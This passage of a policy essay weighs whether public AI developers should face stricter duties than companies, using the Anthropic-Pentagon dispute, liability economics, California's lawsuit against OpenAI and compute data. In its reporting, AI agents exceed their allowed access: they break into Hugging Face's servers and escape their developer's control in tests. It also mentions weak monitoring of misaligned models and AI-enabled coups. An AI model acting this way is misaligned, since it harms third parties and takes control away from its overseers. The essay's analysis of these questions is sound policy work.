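Supporters of Anthropic's position can point out that the law is slow. Congress hasn't decided whether AI may be used to combine millions of Americans' records into individual profiles, so a use can be lawful only because nobody considered it. In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, stressed how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model tends to fail.

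The main objection is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't have a private veto over lawful operations. There is also a practical worry. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic disputes that it ever sought a role in operational decisions, but no commander would want to depend on such a call. The appeals court warned that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

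The accountability objection is a good one, but it applies only to limits set by companies. Congress could put the same two restrictions in a statute, and elected representatives would then be responsible for them. A statute would also work better. Anthropic's terms didn't bind its competitors, so the department could escape them by changing supplier. Anthropic could also have dropped the terms at any time, and it had no way to find out whether the department was following them.

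The dispute also matters for governments that build their own models. Hegseth needed Anthropic's agreement to use Claude without restrictions, and the company's refusal made the disagreement public. If the department had trained an equally capable model itself, it would not have needed anyone's agreement, and the public might never have learned that it wanted to remove the limits. Public development removes a check on the state, even if a weak one. This is a better reason for extra duties on public developers than anything in the Dutch or Australian cases.

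### How far the argument goes

Governments already answer to voters, courts, legislatures and freedom-of-information laws, but the two benefits scandals suggest that these checks are too slow to replace extra AI duties. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running, and Mark Rutte's party came first in the Dutch election two months after his cabinet resigned. From 2017 some members of an Australian tribunal ruled against income averaging, but the government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so other claimants couldn't use them. Courts and parliaments eventually ended both schemes, after hundreds of thousands of people had received demands.

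A duty to assess a system and publish the results before launch could catch problems sooner, but it might not have stopped Robodebt. The Australian government already had legal advice against the scheme, and a department that ignored that advice could also have written a favourable impact assessment. To stop the scheme, an outside body would have needed access to the advice and the power to delay the launch.

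People also can't always walk away from a company. If all the large landlords in a city screen tenants with the same software, someone it wrongly rejects may have nowhere else to apply. The duty should therefore depend on how much a decision matters and how hard it is to escape, whoever makes it. The EU's fundamental rights assessment already works roughly this way, since it covers lenders and some insurers as well as public bodies. Most of the important government decisions would still qualify for stricter duties. Duties on the use of force would fall almost entirely on governments and their contractors, because hardly anyone else may lawfully imprison or kill people.

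Extending these duties from coercive uses to training a model requires another argument. A thief could do the same damage with model weights stolen from a ministry as with weights stolen from a start-up. Similarly, a model that escapes its developer's control is no more dangerous if that developer has state powers. State power is therefore a poor reason to hold public developers to stricter rules than companies on cybersecurity or dangerous-capability testing.

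The power of the state is a good reason to examine how a model responds to illegal orders if the government plans to use it for policing, intelligence or war. Developers influence that behaviour during training, so testing has to start before deployment. A company that trains such a model for the police should do the same tests as a government laboratory. As with classified incident reports, someone outside the agency would need clearance to read the results.

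## Does market discipline make special duties on companies unnecessary?

A company that builds unsafe AI may face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and may lose customers, investors and staff. Government bodies face little of this pressure, which is one argument for giving companies fewer safety duties. Market pressure works for harms that are common, visible and small enough for a company to pay for. It works badly for rare catastrophes, which are the main worry about frontier models. But US law protects federal agencies from the cost of a catastrophe even more thoroughly than bankruptcy protects companies.

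### How markets punish unsafe conduct

Liability is the most direct pressure. Under tort law, a developer that carelessly harms people or property may have to pay the victims. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If most developers cut their hacking tests off from the internet, one that does not will have trouble defending itself in court when its agents escape.

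The victim must prove who caused the harm, though. A woman whose savings disappear may never find out that the thief used AI to get her password, let alone which company's model. Cases can also take years, and most end in a settlement that gives other developers little guidance.

Insurance can make a company pay for the risks it creates before anything goes wrong. An insurer that thinks a developer's security is poor can charge more or refuse cover. But the insurer needs to know how likely a loss is, and nobody has decades of claims data on AI agents that break into other people's servers.

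Customers mostly punish harm to themselves. A bank might drop a chatbot that leaked its records, but it has less reason to care if the same developer's agents attack a third party, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Investors care about anything that could lower the value of their shares, but a risky strategy can still suit them because they can't lose more than they put in, while their possible gains have no limit.

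Skilled staff are scarce, which gives them some influence over companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in those practices. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it is plausible. This kind of pressure works only for practices that recruits can see from outside.

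### What governments have instead

Public bodies answer to voters, legislatures, inspectors general and audit offices. Voters choose between whole governments, so one reckless laboratory is unlikely to decide an election. A legislature can cut the budget of an agency that causes a disaster, but it may have to spend more to fix the problem. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, Congress gave NASA money to replace it.

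US inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from inside federal agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can demand internal documents, which customers can't do, and they can investigate near misses. But they can't order an agency to change, and the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. GAO, the audit office, is safer from this pressure because it works for Congress, but it too can only recommend changes.

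### Why a company might refuse a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society

0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million a year

in expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But suppose the company that has to pay for it has only $10 billion. Bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of its debt to the victims, so the safeguard saves the company just

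0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million a year.

A company that cared only about money would not spend $200 million to save $50 million.

| Who decides | Most they could lose | Yearly saving | Net gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $500 million | $300 million |
| Company with $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 million | −$150 million |
| Company with $40 billion | $40 billion | $200 million | Zero |
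| Agency whose damages someone else pays | Nothing | Nothing | −$200 million |

The largest developers have far more than $40 billion at stake. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in June 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*. A company can't pay its full valuation to victims, since much of it depends on future profits, but the risk of losing that value still gives its owners a reason to prevent a disaster. At this scale of disaster, limited assets are mainly a problem with smaller developers.

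The same problem arises with bigger disasters. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, close to the figures US agencies use to evaluate safety rules, the damage would be $10 trillion, or almost twelve times OpenAI's valuation.

Even a very rich company would refuse the safeguard if it expected to pay less than 40% of the damage, because 40% of $500 million is $200 million. It could easily expect to pay less than that, because some victims would fail to prove their case or would settle for less than their losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair.

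Compulsory insurance would help. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be at least $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so the company would buy the safeguard. But insurers might refuse to sell that much cover. American nuclear power plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident, yet the law caps even their liability at roughly $16 billion.

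Weil proposes two other changes. The first is strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, as the law does for people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. The second is punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked. If there were ten near misses for every $100 billion disaster, charging $10 billion for each near miss would cover the full harm.

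This is a clever answer to the problem of limited assets, but courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. Under that limit, a near miss that did $1 million of damage would usually cost the developer no more than about $10 million, which is far too little.

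### Would a government agency buy it?

A government agency can have the same weak incentive as a company with limited assets, even though the US government could pay $100 billion in damages. The official who decides on the safeguard has to find $200 million in the agency's own budget, while the agency would probably pay none of the damages.

The first reason is the discretionary-function exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act, the law that lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the government is immune if the rules left the official a choice and the choice was of a kind that involves public policy, even if the official chose badly. Suppose the director of a federal laboratory decided to save money by testing a dangerous model without live monitoring. If no rule required monitoring, a court could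 well call this a policy judgment about safety and cost, and victims would get no compensation.

The exception applies to large disasters too. In 1947, fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded on a ship in Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), partly because officials had used their discretion in planning the programme. In 1955, Congress passed a special law to compensate the victims.

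Neither of Weil's proposals would work against a federal agency, because the Act doesn't allow strict liability or punitive damages. Weil accepts that immunity is an obstacle and adds that officials tend to respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

The second reason is that victims who win usually get their money from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation run by the Treasury. An agency pays tort settlements of up to $2,500 from its own budget, but it generally doesn't have to repay the fund for larger ones. The safeguard therefore saves the agency almost no money, whether the victims win or lose.

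If a regulation specifically required every federal laboratory to monitor such tests, the director would have no choice to make, so the exception would not apply. The Berkovitz family, whose baby caught polio from a vaccine, kept their lawsuit alive this way by alleging that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required. The Treasury would still pay, but a trial could force the agency to reveal embarrassing records. Written duties therefore increase the liability of public developers more than that of companies, because victims can already sue companies for ordinary carelessness.

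### Government contractors

Victims could instead sue the contractor that runs a national laboratory. The contractor may be able to use the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). This defence protects a supplier from liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

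A laboratory contractor might fail this test because the Department of Energy would probably let the contractor's scientists decide how to train a model. A company that sold the military a ready-made model would have a similar problem, since the government would have specified little of the design.

Losing in court might still cost a laboratory contractor very little. The Department of Energy generally reimburses these contractors for liabilities that their insurance doesn't cover, unless their managers acted in bad faith or showed poor business judgment. But the contractor has reason to fear losing its fee, or the whole contract when it comes up for renewal.

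### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, in the best recent test of legal pressure on a frontier developer. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. It calls an attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

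The suit relies on two general laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the practices, any profits made from them, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the competition law.

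The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. If the court counted each time as one violation, 80 violations would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than either sum, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

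According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, customers and investors could not have reacted to the others. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had found, and pointed to the reports it had published since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

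This pressure comes from the law, not the market, because a public official brought the case. Such a case would also be hard to bring against a public developer. California courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" subject to suit under the Unfair Competition Law, and sovereign immunity would normally stop California from suing a federal laboratory in state court.

Florida's earlier lawsuit, over harm to ChatGPT users, claims negligence and strict liability and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which would reduce the protection that a company's bankruptcy gives its leaders. Federal employees rarely face the threat of personal liability, because the government takes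 their place as defendant when they negligently injure someone in the course of their work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Investors and customers also need to know how risky a company's models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment (a tendency to act against their developer's intentions) was low. METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, published a review of that part of the report in October.

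METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable of catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed it and removed nothing.

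Anthropic was less open in November. METR had much better access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. This may well be a good reason, since helping competitors go faster could make AI more dangerous, but the redactions still leave investors relying on METR's judgment. In a companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

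Anthropic chose to have these reviews. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to bring in outside evaluators. Concern for its reputation probably contributed to the choice, but reputation has a limited effect while outsiders can't easily compare companies. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still immature.

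### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

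No law required the delay, and competition gave Anthropic a reason not to wait. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor was three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. The delay is therefore the clearest voluntary choice of the three cases, though Anthropic may also hope to impress customers, recruits, legislators and, as it prepares to sell shares to the public, investors.

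It is also a small step. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model and estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic could also decide not to repeat the delay, and its competitors have no obligation to follow.

### Fewer duties, or more?

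Some people conclude from market pressure that companies need fewer duties, while others conclude the opposite. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, so it may be better to make them pay for harm and let them work out how to avoid it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a different light-touch system. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee. Certified developers would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return victims couldn't bring tort claims against them when customers misused their models.

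Ball's system replaces one kind of pressure with another, so it is not an argument for leaving everything to the market. It would also do little for public developers, because a federal laboratory already has much of the legal protection the system offers and would have little reason to volunteer.

One could also conclude the opposite, that companies need more duties because competition rewards speed. Suppose the $200 million safeguard also delays a company's yearly launch by six weeks, and each week costs it $100 million in profits that go to a competitor. The safeguard now costs the company $800 million, more than the $500 million it would save even if it had to pay for all the damage. Society loses much less than $800 million, because the competitor gains most of those profits. A rule requiring both companies to install the safeguard would prevent either from gaining by skipping it.

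For catastrophic risks, this second argument is stronger. Liability can't make a bankrupt company pay, and even a solvent one may lose more by releasing a product late than by being careless. Amodei believes that companies can also push one another to be safer, but he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of development. An established company can gain from rules that newcomers struggle to afford, so his support doesn't prove that the rules are good. For ordinary harms, such as a chatbot leaking a customer's files, lawsuits and lost sales may prevent much of the harm without special duties.

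### States also race

Competition doesn't justify stricter duties on companies alone, because governments also compete with rival states. In October 1960, Soviet engineers were hurrying to launch a new missile before the anniversary of the Revolution when it exploded on the launch pad. The explosion killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and hid the truth for decades. Although no company could have profited from skipping safety checks on that missile, the deadline created much the same pressure to skip them.

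AI could create the same pressure. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a general in charge of a public laboratory could use the same argument against a six-week delay. The general might also find it easier than a company would to avoid a safety rule, just as US agencies can grant themselves waivers from the White House memo on high-impact AI.

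Governments do have a way out of a race that companies lack, because they could agree to slow down together and inspect each other's sites. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if those talks fail. Companies that agreed to delay their products might be breaking competition law, and Ball warns that even sharing safety information could cause them legal trouble.

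## Does the concentration of capability in a few companies justify stricter duties on them?

Only companies have built frontier models so far, and some people think this justifies stricter duties for them. The more a model can do, the more harm it could do if a criminal misused it or its developer lost control of it. A handful of companies hold the most capable models, so regulators should watch those companies closely and can mostly leave other developers alone, including public ones.

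This argument depends on private companies having the best models, which could change. They still had them at the end of 2026, but in June President Trump said the government might take shares in three of the companies, and some people want the government to own them outright.

### Who holds the most capable models

The best public measure of capability is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The same two companies had made the previous leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

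A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Hong also reports that Epoch AI gave the two leading models and four others real tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A regulator can't tell from a general score whether a model could help someone design a pathogen.

The index also misses unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In November Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap between these companies and everyone else may therefore be wider than the index suggests.

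*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that capability is not concentrated, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, have caught up with the leading models at a fraction of the cost. That was wrong by late 2026, when the best open-weight models were some months behind. But passing a law takes much longer than that. A dangerous capability that only two companies' models have this winter may well be available in a model anyone can download by next winter.

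### Who owns the computers

A government could have a secret frontier model that no index includes, but it would struggle to hide the computers, because the largest sites use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second, followed by a site in Abilene that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.

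Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies' share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019, when governments and universities ran many of the leading machines, to 80% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity rose by half every year.

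The companies that own the computers are often not the ones that build the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range | Source of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents nearly all |
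| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

If a government tried to catch up by building its own AI data centre, the largest ones would keep growing during construction. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Congress paid for a public site to match today's largest and it opened in 28 months, the record would, at that rate, have doubled four times by then, and the new site would have a sixteenth of the leader's computing power. The trend may slow, because Epoch AI expects the total supply of chips to limit the top developers within a few years.

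Renting AI computing power would be quicker. Most of it probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a determined government could outbid other customers for it. Taking over a company that already has a frontier model would be quicker still.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most careful case for putting duties on the leading companies. They want the law to cover a large developer's activities as a whole, instead of attaching duties to each model or use. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

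They write about "large business entities", but most of their reasons apply to a government laboratory too.

| Reason to regulate the whole developer | Does it apply to a government laboratory? |
|---|---|
| Some dangers have nothing to do with a model's traits, such as a stolen training method or a disloyal employee | Yes. Foreign spies would be at least as interested |
| Two models can be dangerous together, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about bioweapons and a weaker model that does | Yes, and perhaps more so, since some laboratories hold secret weapons data |
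| Developers use powerful models in-house | Yes. A laboratory might never release its model at all |
| If dangerous traits trigger the duties, developers have a reason not to look for them | Yes. A director could also prefer not to know |
| A failure at a developer with hundreds of millions of users could spread through the economy | Only if the laboratory's model had that many users |

Only the last reason distinguishes companies from public developers, and it depends on the number of users, so a public laboratory that supplied a model to every school and hospital in the country would create the same risk.

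Ball and Ramakrishnan also offer sample wording for a law that would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. OpenAI would qualify, having committed about $50 billion to computing alone for 2026. A public laboratory could also qualify, though Los Alamos would have to spend about a fifth of its budget on AI to do so.

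The government could stay under the threshold by splitting the work among laboratories. If five national laboratories each spent $250 million on parts of one model, the project would cost $1.25 billion but no laboratory would reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try similar tricks, and point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled firms as one. A statute would need to treat laboratories under one department the same way.

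Some of the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would also need adjusting, such as requiring developers to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. A company's board can overrule a chief executive who is moving too fast. At a national laboratory, the department that owns it might be the one pressing for speed, so a risk officer who reported only to that department would have nobody independent to turn to. Their proposal for regular disclosures would need less change. Developers would report periodically on new capabilities and the tests they have done, whether or not they have released anything. That suits a laboratory that keeps its model in-house better than California's transparency reports do.

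### Treating suppliers as part of the state

Another argument for special duties on companies is based on the work they do for governments. In *AI Systems as State Actors*, a 2019 *Columbia Law Review* article, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argue that courts should sometimes hold private AI suppliers to the Constitution, as if they were part of the state. When an agency relies on a company's software to make decisions, a person harmed by a mistake may get no answer from either, because the officials may be unable to explain it and the company can reply that it is a private business and its code is a trade secret.

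Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud. Private companies had helped build the system, and claimants sued them along with state officials.

The law makes such claims difficult. Courts treat a private party as a state actor only in limited circumstances, such as when it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to the state alone or acts jointly with officials. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor under contract to treat prisoners was a state actor. But government funding isn't enough, and in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, although public funds made up at least 90% of its budget. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court stressed that very few functions have traditionally belonged to the state alone.

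Suppliers to the federal government have a further defence. The main statute for constitutional lawsuits covers people who act under state law, not federal law. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a prisoner claim constitutional damages from a company that ran a halfway house for the federal prison service. A veteran wrongly denied treatment because of a company's software probably couldn't claim such damages from the company either.

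Crawford and Schultz have identified a real gap, but filling it would do little about frontier risks. The Constitution might entitle a benefit claimant to notice and a hearing, but it wouldn't require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or guard its weights. The theory also fits a small firm that writes software to calculate disability benefits much better than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose general-purpose models usually leave the decision to the customer. It supports duties for companies that do the state's work, however capable their models are.

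### Government stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares. Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic was staying out. The government had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

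Opponents soon objected. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security or sharing the wealth. His warning is fair, but state control could be justified for a more dangerous technology even if it wasn't for the telephone. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because they had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

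A minority government stake in OpenAI would give the regulator a financial interest in the company, though OpenAI would remain a private developer because private shareholders would still control it. At OpenAI's June valuation, a 10% stake would be worth about $85 billion. If a safety order cut the company's value by a quarter, the government would lose about $21 billion.

Rivals would also have grounds for suspicion. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came a week after Trump's remarks. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it could have profited from its own order. Even if officials had acted only for security reasons, they would have had trouble convincing anyone of that.

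### Nationalisation

Spencer Ackerman goes much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". People who accept the comparison have a reason to favour public ownership, since hardly anyone would let a private company keep nuclear missiles. Public ownership would also remove shareholders' pressure to release products quickly.

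But nationalisation would give the most capable models to the government, which already controls the army and the police. Companies could no longer refuse its requests the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. A leader who wanted to stage the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would have fewer people to persuade.

It could also reduce the developer's legal duties:

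| Source of duties | Private frontier developer | The same developer after a federal takeover |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | Possibly exempt, because the law covers "nongovernmental" organisations |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Might not count as a "person", and could leave lawful federal activity out of its risk assessments |
| US Constitution | Rarely applies | Probably applies |
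| Claims for damages | Ordinary tort law | Depends on how much immunity Congress gave it |

Constitutional protection is the one clear gain from nationalisation. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for free speech purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its board. A nationalised AI developer with a similar structure would owe people constitutional rights directly, without the difficulties that Crawford and Schultz's theory faces. But it could lose its duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents just as it became most powerful.

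### A single national project

Some proposals would combine the leading projects or put the government in charge of a new one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The Genesis Mission is much more modest because it aims to develop AI for science.

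Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), considering three main effects.

- **Racing.** Western companies would stop competing with one another, but China might respond to a single American project by speeding up.
- **Security.** One project would have less to guard and could get more help from the state. It would also be a more tempting target, and might attract more serious attacks.
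- **Power.** Whoever ran the project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, so there would be fewer checks on them.

Forethought found that merging the projects into one would have unclear effects on racing and security but a bad effect on the distribution of power, and tentatively concluded that it would do more harm than good. It also thought people should work mainly on making either outcome safer, since a well-governed single project could be better than several reckless ones.

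Someone who thinks commercial racing is the greatest danger might reasonably disagree. In the earlier example of a safeguard that delayed a company's launch, the company would not lose $600 million in business if it merged with its competitor. A single project could accept a six-week delay much more easily than Anthropic can.

How much of that benefit would survive depends on how foreign governments respond. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a US effort to build AI that could dominate them, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Any government could find the data centres, since outside researchers already locate them from satellite images. Fear of sabotage might then push the project to finish sooner.

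A single project would also be harder to check. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. After a merger, nobody outside the project would have a comparable model or much experience building one. Outside testers would therefore need a right of access from the start, because a project with a monopoly and military secrecy would have little reason to invite them later.

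### Duties that follow the capability

The argument from concentration depends on what models can do, and it applies to companies only because they own the models. If Los Alamos trained a model as capable as Fable 5.2, the same reasoning would apply to Los Alamos. The argument therefore supports a duty on anyone whose model has a dangerous capability, whether the owner is a company or a government.

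Duties that bind only companies can still work as a stopgap. As long as no government has a frontier model, a law like New York's covers every frontier developer. Legislators might also worry that including public bodies would bring the Pentagon into the debate and delay a law that companies need now.

That worry has some merit, but waiting is also risky. Neutral wording would be easy to adopt today because no agency would have to change what it is doing. It would be harder to adopt once a public project had a budget, a deadline and supporters in the legislature. Passing a new law could also take too long. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was before parliament for two and a half years and died without being passed.

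Neutral wording leaves open how far beyond the leading developers the duties should extend. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss dangerous models from developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They argue that strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

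It would help to separate the search for new dangers from protection against known ones. The leading companies will usually encounter a new danger first, so it makes sense to require the most intensive testing from them alone. Suppose that testing showed in January that the best model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Only its developer would need a safeguard at that point. A year later, a start-up and a state university might each have a model with the same ability, and both would need a safeguard too. If either planned to let people download the weights, a filter that users could remove wouldn't be enough.

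## Do public bodies obey safety rules as well as companies do?

One study found that public power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke environmental rules slightly more often than similar private ones. But another found that public sites improve more than private ones after a regulator acts against them.

There is less evidence on AI. Compliance is patchy among both agencies and companies, and they are hard to compare fairly because they have mostly been subject to different rules.

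### Clean air and drinking water

Environmental law offers a good comparison because governments and companies often run the same kinds of plant under the same statute. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) used official records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act. They also studied 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

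The study adjusted for each site's size and earlier violations, for poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county, and for differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public sites compared with private | Absolute gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital out of compliance with clean-air rules during the year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
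| Plant or hospital with a high-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | About 1 point | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year | Yes |
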